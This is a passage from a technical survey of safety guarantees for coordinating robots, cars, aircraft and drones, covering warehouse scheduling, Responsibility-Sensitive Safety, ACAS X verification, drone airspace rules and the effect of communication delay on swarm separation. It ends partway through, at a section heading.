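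The safety theorem follows from a stronger statement, proved by induction, that the position of the robot ahead never conflicts with any position the other will pass through while catching up. This holds at the start, when neither has made progress. If only the robot behind moves, fewer positions remain to consider. If the robot ahead moves, it has just checked all of those positions for conflicts. If the robots are level, they stay on the diagonal when both move, and the margin prevents a conflict when only one does. Because the statement also covers the other robot's current position, the two never collide.

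The rule prevents deadlock because it only stops a robot that is ahead of another, so the robot with the least progress is always free to go. Cap and colleagues conclude that every robot reaches its goal if the disturbances are "non-prohibitive", meaning that all robots will eventually arrive under any controller that always lets at least one unfinished robot proceed. This assumption already contains much of the theorem's conclusion. A robot that breaks down for good violates it, and the robots due to pass after that robot may then wait forever, although none will collide.

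RMTRACK allows for robots that run late but not for robots that leave their paths. It also requires each robot to know the others' progress. Old progress data are safe because progress never decreases, so they only make a robot check more positions than necessary.

Cap and colleagues compared RMTRACK with ALLSTOP, which halts the whole fleet whenever one robot is blocked. If each of n robots has a probability q of being blocked at each step, ALLSTOP multiplies the average travel time by 1/(1 − q)ⁿ. With 50 robots and q = 10%, a 25-second trip takes about 81 minutes, compared with 28 seconds if robots never had to wait for one another. In the same three simulated layouts as the ORCA tests, RMTRACK's travel times stayed close to the lower bound, which assumes no waiting for other robots. However, the tests used random, independent blockages and layouts in which no robot's start or goal completely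 blocked the others.

### Changing the order during the run

A fixed order is safe but can be slow. If the first vehicle due at a crossing is late, every vehicle scheduled after it waits, and so do the vehicles waiting for those. The planner could let another vehicle go first, but changing the order at a single cell can cause a deadlock. Suppose vehicle B is due to follow vehicle A through a corridor two cells long, and the planner reverses their order only at the second cell. B cannot enter the first cell until A has moved on to the second, and A cannot enter the second until B has passed through it.

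The switchable dependency graph in *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) avoids this by choosing the order at all the crossings together. An optimiser repeatedly sets the arrows' directions to reduce total travel time while keeping the fleet free of deadlock. Another method, the bidirectional temporal plan graph, identifies before the run which arrows can safely point either way. At those crossings, the first vehicle to arrive goes first.

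Replanning can also change the paths themselves, but it takes time and may return the same plan. Zahrádka and colleagues tested when it is worthwhile in 1,300 simulated experiments with 5 to 25 vehicles, in which an intruder blocked a cell on one vehicle's path for seven seconds. Their system replanned once if the delay would make any vehicle wait over two seconds longer than planned. This happened in about a third of the experiments, and in those, replanning removed 27% of the extra travel time the intruder caused, compared with 7% for replanning at a random moment. In two cases, randomly timed replanning did noticeably worse than keeping the old plan, because the new plan made another vehicle wait for the blocked one.

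The changeover also has to be safe, because if some vehicles were still following the old graph while others used the new one, two of them could have permission to enter the same cell. In these simulations, the server stops issuing actions, lets the vehicles finish what they are doing, and then builds a new graph from their new positions.

In a later study, *Should I Replan?*, Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how much time replanning would save. It uses 18 kinds of measurement, such as how far the fleet is behind schedule and how many vehicles are waiting. On a dataset of 12,000 experiments, the method achieved up to 94.6% of the possible reduction in delay. The network only decides when to replan, so a wrong prediction can waste time but cannot let a vehicle into an occupied cell.

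### From the graph to the floor

On a graph, vehicles have no width and every move takes one step, so a plan without conflicts can still cause a collision on a real floor when every vehicle is on time. In the original plan for the two crossing aisles, A moves into C during the same step in which B moves out. If the cells are 1 metre apart, halfway through the step A is half a metre west of C's centre and B is half a metre north of it. Their centres are 0.71 metres apart, so round vehicles 0.8 metres wide collide. A 1-robust plan prevents this collision when B is on time, but if B is one step late, A again enters as B leaves. The dependency graph prevents the collision in both cases, because A cannot start until B has finished its move.

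Turning also takes up extra space. Hönig and colleagues' condition for keeping shelves apart treats them as squares aligned with the grid. A shelf 0.9 metres wide fits in a 1-metre cell, but if it turns with its robot, its corners reach 0.64 metres from its centre, and the edge of a shelf in the next cell is only 0.55 metres from that centre.

Acceleration makes equal time steps unrealistic. A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes 6 seconds to cover 3 metres if it stops after every metre, but 3.5 seconds if it drives straight through. Hönig and colleagues let robots combine consecutive moves this way. A robot can queue a move into a cell only after the vehicles due there earlier have left, so the faster motion doesn't affect the guarantee.

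*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Nonlinear Dynamics and Bounded Disturbances* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents S2M2, a planner that accounts for these physical effects. S2M2 gives each vehicle a path made of straight segments. Before planning, it computes how far the vehicle could stray from any such path, given its dynamics and a limit on disturbances, and adds that distance to the vehicle's radius. If two vehicles each have a radius of 0.5 metres and a possible error of 0.2 metres, their planned positions must stay at least 1.4 metres apart. The guarantee holds only if disturbances stay within the limit and each segment lasts long enough for the vehicle to settle after a turn, which takes 3 seconds in one of the paper's examples.

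### When the theorem assumes that a plan exists

*A MILP-Based Solution to Multi-Agent Motion Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Jaitly, Cline and Farzan, 2025) also presents a method that plans in continuous space. The method divides the floor into convex regions and assigns each vehicle a sequence of neighbouring regions. It then chooses every vehicle's position at each time step by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some yes-or-no variables.

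The requirement that two vehicles stay at least d apart is not linear, so the program checks their separation along a set of fixed directions, usually eight in the plane. If c is a direction of length 1, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the two positions, at least one direction must satisfy

c · (pⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ s,

where s is a threshold. The yes-or-no variables select the direction.

Jaitly and colleagues prove that the program has a solution, that a standard solver finds one in finite time, and that the resulting trajectories are safe. But the theorem assumes that suitable region sequences exist, along with trajectories through them that satisfy every constraint. This is feasibility, the fifth of the recurring assumptions. If the program has no solution for one choice of regions, the method tries another until it succeeds or runs out of time. If time runs out, parked vehicles can stay where they are, but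 moving ones need a fallback that the theorem does not provide.

The guarantee also assumes that the threshold s is large enough to ensure the separation distance d. Jaitly and colleagues recommend s = d/√2, which is too small. A separation of s along one direction guarantees a distance of only s, so for d = 1 metre, two vehicles 0.71 metres apart can pass the test. Setting s = d fixes this, though with eight directions the program then sometimes requires slightly more distance than necessary (up to 8%).

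The constraints also apply only at the time steps. Suppose d is 1 metre and two vehicles stand at 0 and 1 metre on a line. If they swap places in one step, they are 1 metre apart before and after, so the program accepts the move even with s = d. Jaitly and colleagues rely on short time steps to prevent such violations, but using more steps makes the problem slower to solve. Their four-vehicle test took 0.42 seconds with 12 steps and 21.5 seconds with 50. A designer could instead require the vehicles to be at least s apart along the same direction at both ends of a step. If both drive in straight lines at constant speed, their separation along that direction changes linearly, so it cannot fall below s during the step.

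## What can be guaranteed on public roads and in shared airspace?

In a warehouse, one operator chooses the rule and installs it on every vehicle. On public roads and in shared airspace, vehicles have different owners and makers, and people drive or fly many of them. The rule has to be a standard or a law that each maker implements separately, and the guarantee depends on the parties all following it toward one another, even though they cannot inspect one another's software.

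The guarantee is usually weaker as well. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car has no room to escape, and it could rule out such situations only by staying parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a collision, rather than one that is never in a collision.

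They also reject mileage as proof of safety. Human driving leads to roughly one fatality per million hours, and they argue that society will expect machines to have a rate a thousand times lower. Confirming that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and RSS defines "reasonable" through numerical limits on how road users behave. Each car must be ready for the worst that others can do within those limits, and may ignore anything beyond them.

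When one car follows another, the worst case has three parts. The car ahead brakes as hard as the limit allows. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may be speeding up during that time. It then brakes only as hard as the rule obliges it to. Write v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the greatest acceleration during the response, b for the least braking the rear car must then apply, and B for the hardest braking the front car may use. The safe distance between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper is

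d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

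| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel at the present speed before the rear car responds | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) | Braking to a stop from the new speed, 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| −v_f²/(2B) | Distance the front car still covers while it stops | −25 m |
| Total | | 40.4 m |

The formula compares only the two stopping points, so the proof has to show that the cars can't touch earlier. Once their speeds are equal, the front car stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. This reasoning requires b to be smaller than B. If a lorry ahead could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and the car behind always braked at 8, the formula would give a safe distance of zero, but the car would need about 1.9 metres because it gets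 closer to the lorry before its own brakes take effect.

### Proper response

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap falls below d_min, and prescribes a proper response. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car is only required not to brake harder than B.

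The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction over stretches of time. When a gap becomes dangerous, it is still as large as d_min, which by definition is enough room for the proper response. The cars therefore cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and in both cases the next stretch starts from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for motion along the lane. It also compiles the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, which addresses part of the assumption that the software is correct.

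RSS treats sideways motion in the same way. Two cars are a safe sideways distance apart if they could steer towards each other for the response time, then cancel their sideways motion, and still have a small gap between them. Two cars are in danger only when the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both too small, and the proper response applies to whichever distance became too small last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance became too small last, so the drifting car must stop drifting. If one car closes in on another in the same lane, the rear car must brake.

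When a vehicle has several neighbours, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint in its barrier filter. RSS avoids this along the lane because each car ahead only sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest one. If it is too close to a car ahead, it must brake at a rate of at least b, and for the sake of the car behind, it must not brake harder than B. Since b is smaller than B, some braking rate always satisfies both requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding a well-meant rule could easily create a conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

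The paper's main theorem is that if every car always makes the proper response, no collisions occur. It first covers roads with any number of parallel lanes. Further definitions extend it to vehicles that cannot see each other and to junctions, where the car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other's route. The theorem assumes correct sensing, which the paper treats separately, and that every road user, including pedestrians, stays within the limits.

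### What blame adds

Few roads will meet that condition soon, so the practical guarantee is about blame. Under RSS, a road user who did not make the proper response is responsible for the collision. The claim that a compliant car never causes a collision is therefore true by definition. The substantive claim is that when two road users who can see each other collide, at least one must have broken the rule.

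Hidden vehicles weaken even this guarantee. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a third that has stopped in the lane. If the follower cannot swerve or stop in time, it hits the stationary car despite having complied with RSS, which lets it assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. The car that swerved broke the rule but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is unclear here. Without the assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 10 metres per second squared would have to stay 45 metres behind the car ahead in case it concealed an obstacle. They note that ordinary highway traffic drives much closer than that.

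A car can also do serious harm without being to blame under RSS. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when an approaching car is already closer than the safe distance, RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting the pedestrian. RSS does offer some protection when another road user fails to respond properly, because the car must then take an evasive manoeuvre if one exists that doesn't breach its duties to anyone else. But the car plans this manoeuvre by predicting that the offender will carry on as before, so RSS can't guarantee that it will work.

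*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and treats the line between aggressive and assertive driving as a social choice. The numerical limits in the RSS formulas determine where that line falls.

### How much depends on the parameters

The theorem holds for any values that satisfy its conditions, but it protects people only if real road users stay within those values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If a car assumes the one ahead could stop instantly, it must treat every car as stationary, and the safe distance in the example rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590.

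The limits for pedestrians show how strong such assumptions can be. For a standing pedestrian, the paper uses a response time of half a second and a limit of 2 metres per second squared on both acceleration and braking. These values imply that the pedestrian will move at most half a metre before stopping, but someone who runs into the road without looking will go much further.

Different makers also need to use compatible values. Suppose one maker's cars are programmed to assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, but another's brake at up to 8. At 20 metres per second, the first maker's formula gives a following distance of 32 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 and the follower does the least its rule requires, the follower runs into it at about 8 metres per second, even though each car has followed its own version of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues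 therefore want regulators to set the values, allowing for wet or icy roads and for the faster reactions of machines. If makers could change these values after approval, the public standard would no longer fix the rule that the safety proof depends on.

### Taking turns on a street grid

RSS does not guarantee that cars reach their destinations. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents a protocol with proofs of both safety and liveness, meaning that cars do eventually arrive. It models traffic as a game on a grid of streets. Every car takes a turn in each time step, and among cars travelling in the same direction, those further ahead choose first.

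Every car's backup action is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. A car may choose only moves that avoid a collision now and leave every car's backup action safe afterwards. The safety proof is an induction like the one for R3R, with braking as the fallback.

Lane changes cause most of the conflicts between cars. Before changing lanes, a car sends a request to any car beside or behind it whose planned move conflicts with its own. Each car counts the steps it has gone without making progress. The car with the highest count in the group wins, and identity numbers break ties. A car that receives a request and loses must brake. A car may not send a request if the other car could not make enough room even by braking fully.

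The count guarantees that a waiting car eventually wins, but not that it arrives. Streets form loops, and a full loop can deadlock, like the ring of one-way aisles on a warehouse floor. Cai and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of cars. If the smallest loop has M grid points outside the junctions, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars. With a smallest loop of 40 points, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars, even if the network spans a whole city.

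In 300 simulated runs on three road layouts, no cars collided, and none deadlocked even with more traffic than the limit allows. By the end, 36% to 77% of the cars had arrived, depending on the layout. New cars entered throughout, so the rest were not necessarily stuck.

The protocol needs far more cooperation than RSS. Cars must exchange intentions and counts without errors, share the same dynamics, and drive only where traffic lights control every junction and no direction has more than two lanes. Cai and colleagues do not model pedestrians, cyclists or imperfect sensors. The result shows that a common protocol can provide both safety and progress, but it doesn't yet apply to roads with mixed traffic.

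### Climb and descend advice

Aviation has had a shared avoidance rule for decades. After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided in the 1970s to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). As a last resort, when controllers and pilots have failed to separate two aircraft, TCAS tells the pilot to change or hold vertical speed.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate by radio. The first unit to choose between climbing and descending sends its choice to the other, which picks the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This settles which side each vehicle should take, a major difficulty with velocity rules. Avoiding a collision still depends on both pilots following the advice, and two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 after TCAS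 and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, point out that an early proof for TCAS, by Lygeros and Lynch in 1997, assumed that the two aircraft had received opposite advice and derived a minimum vertical separation from that assumption. The proof does not establish whether the coordination results in opposite advice.

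The FAA designed a successor, ACAS X, around a large table. Each entry describes an encounter by quantities such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative height and their speeds, and lists a score for each piece of advice the system could give. The designers computed the scores by dynamic programming, working backwards from possible outcomes. The scores include a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty for each alert, because pilots would not accept a system that interrupted them constantly. ACAS X picks the advice with the best expected score, so its design trades some safety for fewer interruptions.

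### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

Jeannin and colleagues worked out when each type of advice is safe, proved those conditions correct in KeYmaera X, and compared them with the table. They could not verify the table directly because it divides the possible encounters into 29 million regions.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach each other head-on at a combined 800 feet per second, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards by at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required climb rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away then, so the advice is safe if the climb begins when they are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and flies level in the meantime,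 they must be at least 8,900 feet apart when the advice is given.

The full conditions cover every response that the advice permits, including a steeper climb. The theorem is that if each piece of advice meets its condition when ACAS X issues it, and the pilot complies, a near mid-air collision cannot occur. The conditions use symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as the pilot's delay and acceleration, so engineers can apply the same conditions to later versions of the table without a new proof.

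In the comparison, Jeannin and colleagues first looked at about 196 billion entries with no earlier advice in force. In roughly 15 billion of them, the table's advice did not meet its condition, although some other advice would have. Many of these cases were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it later.

They therefore proved a second theorem, for advice that is acceptable as long as a later instruction can still correct it. Checking all 648 billion entries against this condition took about eight days on 480 processor cores. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million entries (at most 0.14%) failed even though a safe alternative existed. In another 11 to 14 billion, no available advice met the condition. These figures can't be converted into a risk per flight, because many entries describe rare encounters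 and the conditions are somewhat stricter than necessary.

Collision-avoidance advice can create a danger. In one failure, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, the climbing aircraft will be about 560 feet above the other when they pass. The advice from the ACAS X table was for the climbing pilot to stop climbing. If the pilot levels off, the two aircraft will pass about 30 feet apart in height, unless a later instruction prevents it. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

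Jeannin and colleagues state two limits of the comparison. They assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and they checked only the table's entries, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. They therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

The theorems also assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, which is unlikely if its pilot has just seen the danger or received avoidance advice. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces this assumption with a game in which the other aircraft may manoeuvre within set limits, even in the most harmful way. The paper proves that, from certain starting conditions, the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids the near collision. The equipped aircraft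 must be able to out-accelerate the other vertically, because no strategy works against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The theorem shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, so engineers would still have to check that the table recommends it.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the original ACAS X proof at hundreds of hours, and presents a method that automatically derives a formula for the safe region from the flight path. More work comes from stating the same condition in two forms, one suited to the proof and one that a computer can check quickly against the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem from the first form to the second without proving it from scratch.

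### Reserved airspace for drones

Small delivery drones fly low, often over areas without air traffic control, and several companies may serve the same neighbourhood. ASTM F3548, a 2021 standard from ASTM International, specifies how the operators' software services exchange flight plans, so that operators can plan around one another's drones before take-off.

An operator describes a flight as one or more four-dimensional volumes, each a block of airspace with start and end times. The operator's service looks up which other services have flights nearby, obtains their volumes and checks for overlaps. Suppose one company has reserved a corridor from 10:00 to 10:04, and another wants to cross it at the same height between 10:03 and 10:06. The second company has to fly later, choose another height or go around. If no overlap remains, its service records the reservation so that later planners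 can find it.

The guarantee resembles the one for buffered Voronoi cells. If two volumes never overlap and each drone stays inside its own, the drones cannot collide. Operators need to agree only on the volumes, so they can keep their planning software and their customers' addresses private. But two volumes may touch, so keeping a minimum distance between the drones requires a margin inside each volume for navigation errors and wind.

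The argument no longer applies once a drone leaves its volume, which can happen just because it is late. If its reservation ended at 10:04, a drone still in its corridor at 10:05 is outside its volume, even if it is exactly on its path. Under the standard, its service must declare the flight nonconforming, publish the airspace where the drone may now be, and notify the services that manage nearby flights. If the drone cannot return to its plan, the flight becomes contingent, so other operators know to expect an emergency. The standard does not prescribe how other drones should avoid the stray one, so that task falls to the operators and to any onboard equipment that can detect and avoid other aircraft.

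Reservations can also change before or during a flight. A higher-priority operation, such as a medical emergency, may plan through a volume that is already reserved, and the lower-priority operator then has to move. Aircraft outside the system, such as a helicopter or a hobbyist's drone, reserve nothing and can fly through a reserved corridor without any service detecting them, so planning before flight protects participants only from one another.

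### The law in late 2026

Routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight still need individual approval in the United States. On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal to replace these exemptions with a general rule, Part 108. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the text since 10 July.

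FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that the pending drone rule will cover safe separation distances, aircraft manufacture, security and record-keeping. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that the final text would closely follow the published proposal. He attributed part of the delay to concern about tying the rule to technology that might soon be out of date. Naming a specific avoidance method in law makes it easier to check reciprocity, but harder to replace that method with a better one.

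The most disputed part of the proposal is who gives way. Drones operating under Part 108 would have priority over crewed aircraft by default, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). The drone would have to yield in four cases: when the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position electronically, when that aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments in the first consultation addressed these provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, and in January 2026 the FAA asked for more comments on them.

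The proposal assigns the duty to avoid a collision according to what each side can detect. A drone can reliably yield to an aircraft that broadcasts its position. If the aircraft does not broadcast, its pilot must avoid the drone, but may have great difficulty seeing a small one in time. As with RSS, assigning the duty settles who is at fault after a collision, but it prevents the collision only if the responsible party can act. The proposal also requires drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, which matters most when the pilot does not see the drone.

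In the European Union, most flights beyond the operator's sight need an authorisation from a national aviation authority, based on a risk assessment. Since January 2023, a separate regulation has let member states designate zones called U-space for denser drone traffic. Before each flight there, the operator must obtain an authorisation from a certified service provider, which checks whether the flight plan overlaps with others in space and time. Providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. Crewed aircraft that enter such a zone without air traffic control service must make their position electronically visible to the service providers. Under the US proposal, a crewed aircraft could fly without doing so but would usually lose its right of way to drones.

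## What do late, noisy or missing data do to separation?

A vehicle's broadcast position is already out of date when another vehicle acts on it. Most of the proofs described so far assume that such data are current, or at least correct within stated limits. When that assumption fails, vehicles can follow their rules exactly and still collide, because each is responding to its neighbour's earlier position.

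### Obeying the rule for an old position

Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulate drones with a barrier filter, and their settings show how this happens. Two drones touch when their centres are 0.30 metres apart, and the filter should keep them at least 0.70 metres apart. The simulated drones can change velocity at once, so the barrier needs no term for braking. It is h = s² − 0.70², where s is the separation in metres. The condition on its rate of change then limits the speed at which two drones may approach each other:

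closing speed ≤ 20 × (s² − 0.49)/(2s)

When two drones are 1 metre apart, the limit on their closing speed is 5.1 metres per second. With current data, the limit falls as they get closer and reaches zero at 0.70 metres. Suppose each drone measures a separation of 1 metre and then receives no new measurement for 150 milliseconds. Each stores the other's position relative to its own, so both filters keep using 1 metre and permitting 5.1 metres per second. At that speed, the drones close 0.77 metres in that time and collide. If the next measurement had come after 125 milliseconds, they would still have been 0.36 metres apart.

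### The delay budget

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how old the data may be. If the filter keeps the estimated separation at 0.70 metres or more, a collision requires an estimate that is wrong by more than 0.40 metres. An estimate goes wrong at the speed at which the two vehicles move relative to each other, so the tolerable age is

delay budget = spare margin / relative speed

With a margin of 0.40 metres and a relative speed of 0.8 metres per second, the budget is 0.5 seconds.

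Mikołajczyk and colleagues call this a scaling argument rather than a guarantee, mainly because nobody knows in advance how fast vehicles will be moving when they come close. In one set of their simulations, the first drones to touch were closing at 4.0 to 5.1 metres per second, which cuts the budget to between 78 and 100 milliseconds. A figure that holds for any motion would have to assume that each drone is flying at its top speed of 8 metres per second, which cuts the budget to 25 milliseconds.

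Even that figure leaves out measurement noise, which uses up part of the same margin. The calculation also assumes that the estimated separation never falls below 0.70 metres, but it can whenever the filter uses slack or a new measurement shows that the neighbour has already come closer.

### A swarm on one radio channel

Delay matters more as a fleet grows if all its vehicles share a channel. In the simulated swarm, each drone has one time slot per cycle, during which the others measure its distance and direction. With 5-millisecond slots, a cycle takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and half a second for 100.

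The drones start in a chamber and fly through a gate 2.31 metres wide to a shared goal. A precomputed velocity field steers them there, with a correction that directs them away from crowds, and each drone's barrier filter then adjusts the velocity. If the filter cannot satisfy all its constraints, it relaxes the ones between drones by the smallest amount that gives a solution. Mikołajczyk and colleagues varied the slot length separately from the number of drones to compare swarms of different sizes at the same cycle time.

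| Cycle time | 25 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest without any collision | 175 ms | 125 ms | 125 ms |
| Share of drones that collided at 150 ms | 0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Share of drones that collided at 250 ms | 7% | 48% | 95% |

Larger swarms are also more crowded, but crowding at the start accounts for only part of the difference between swarm sizes. When the smaller swarms started at the same spacing as the largest, their shares at 250 milliseconds rose to 19% and 54%.

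The control run, which kept the measurement noise but removed the delay, had no collisions at any swarm size or in any of three layouts, so the delay caused the collisions. But noise made the delay more dangerous. The main runs drew a new error every 10 milliseconds, whereas a real receiver keeps one measurement, with its error, until the next arrives. With errors held this way, 0.2% of the drones in a swarm of 100 collided at a cycle time of 75 milliseconds, 6.3% at 100 milliseconds and 48% at 125 milliseconds. Without delay, held errors caused no collisions.

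The swarm moves in a plane, follows velocity commands perfectly and loses no messages. Drones that collide fly on undamaged and can hit others, so the point at which collisions begin is more informative than how steeply they rise afterwards. No collisions occurred in 250 runs at cycle times up to 125 milliseconds, which puts the average chance of a collision per run below 1.2% with 95% confidence. For a single configuration with 30 runs, the same method only puts that chance below 10%.

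### Prediction and wider margins

A drone can compensate for delay by estimating where its neighbour is now. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested two ways to do this: a straight line fitted through the neighbour's last four reported positions, and a small neural network given the same four reports and their ages. They counted a cycle time as tolerable if at most 5% of the drones collided. The line fit multiplied the longest tolerable cycle time by 1.4 to 1.7, and the network multiplied it by about 2.3. With held errors, the network did no better than the line fit, and the limit for 100 drones was about 175 milliseconds with either method.

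Poor prediction caused more collisions than no prediction. Drawing a line through only the last two reports turns ordinary noise into a large velocity error. With this method, 84% of a 50-drone swarm collided at a cycle time of 250 milliseconds, compared with 48% without prediction. Even the network's predictions caused a few collisions at short cycle times, where the swarm had none without prediction. A designer should therefore switch prediction on only when the cycle time exceeds the limit for uncorrected data.

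Widening the filter's distance from 0.70 to 0.90 metres raised the share of drones that collided in the 50-drone swarm from 48% to 72%, and at 1.30 metres it was still 63%. The crowd in front of the gate had no room for the wider spacing, so the filter had to relax its constraints more often, in 7% of cases at 0.90 metres and 12% at 1.30 metres, compared with 1% at 0.70 metres. The result depends on the filter being able to relax its constraints. If drones had to stop when they ran out of room, a wider margin would more likely have caused a jam.

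In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) also predict each neighbour's current state from its last message and the message's age. They pass the prediction to a neural network controller, which they train together with its barrier function. In their simulations, a controller trained without accounting for delay became much less safe when messages were late, and prediction recovered much of the lost safety. The training penalises violations of the barrier condition only at sampled states, so it doesn't prove that the condition holds between them.

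### Sets that grow with age

A planner can restore the proof by replacing the estimated position with a set of positions that must contain the true one. If a neighbour can fly at 8 metres per second and its last report is 125 milliseconds old, it is within 1 metre of the reported position. The consistency condition in the general proof by Shah and colleagues then holds however late the next message is, provided that the planner knows how old the last one was. If messages stop, the set grows until the vehicle has no room to move and stands still, so missing data delay the vehicle without making it less safe.

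Shah and colleagues update their ellipses with a set-membership filter, a relative of the Kalman filter that keeps every position compatible with the measurements so far. This adds the assumption that no measurement error exceeds a fixed bound. As long as that holds, the true position stays inside the ellipse. Errors in real sensors seldom have such a bound. In the simulated swarm, the distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, so the chance that a measured distance is more than 0.40 metres too long is about three in 100,000. But 100 drones make about 100,000 measurements a second, so about three errors of that size occur every second.

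### Waiting out the delay

Two vehicles that exchange planned trajectories may announce conflicting plans at almost the same moment, each before it has heard from the other. R3R's proof excludes this case by assuming that messages arrive instantly. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MADER*, introduced a drone planner that allows for message delays. Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, added a proof that a drone always has a collision-free trajectory to follow.

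A drone broadcasts a new trajectory as a proposal while it continues to fly its committed one. For a fixed period, called the delay check, it compares the proposal with any trajectories it receives from other drones. If it finds no conflict, it commits to the proposal and broadcasts the commitment. Otherwise it stays on the old trajectory. The guarantee requires the check to last at least as long as the longest possible message delay.

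Suppose messages take at most 0.5 seconds to arrive, and each drone checks for conflicts for 0.5 seconds before committing to a proposal. Drone A sends a proposal at 0 seconds and drone B sends a conflicting one at 0.2. A's proposal reaches B by 0.5 seconds, and B checks until 0.7, so B will find the conflict and drop its proposal. The drone that proposes later always receives the earlier proposal before its check ends. If the check lasted only 0.2 seconds, A could commit at 0.2 seconds and B at 0.4, both before A's proposal reached B.

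In simulations with delays, this planner produced collision-free trajectories in every run, while the next best method that lets drones plan at independent times did so in 83%. Kondo and colleagues also flew six real drones at up to 5.8 metres per second among two moving obstacles. Messages took 49.8 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 483 milliseconds. A check long enough to cover the slowest one lasts almost ten times the average delay, and a drone at top speed flies 2.8 metres in that time.

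The proof needs a known upper limit on message delay. Test flights can't establish that limit, because a later message could be slower than any they recorded, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. The method also doesn't handle lost messages. Kondo and colleagues describe an alternative, AsyncBVC, that tolerates both lost messages and unknown delays. It keeps new trajectories behind the geometric planes that separated the vehicles in the past, which leaves the vehicles less room, and it guarantees separation only at the discrete times it checks.

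### Replanning without a shared clock

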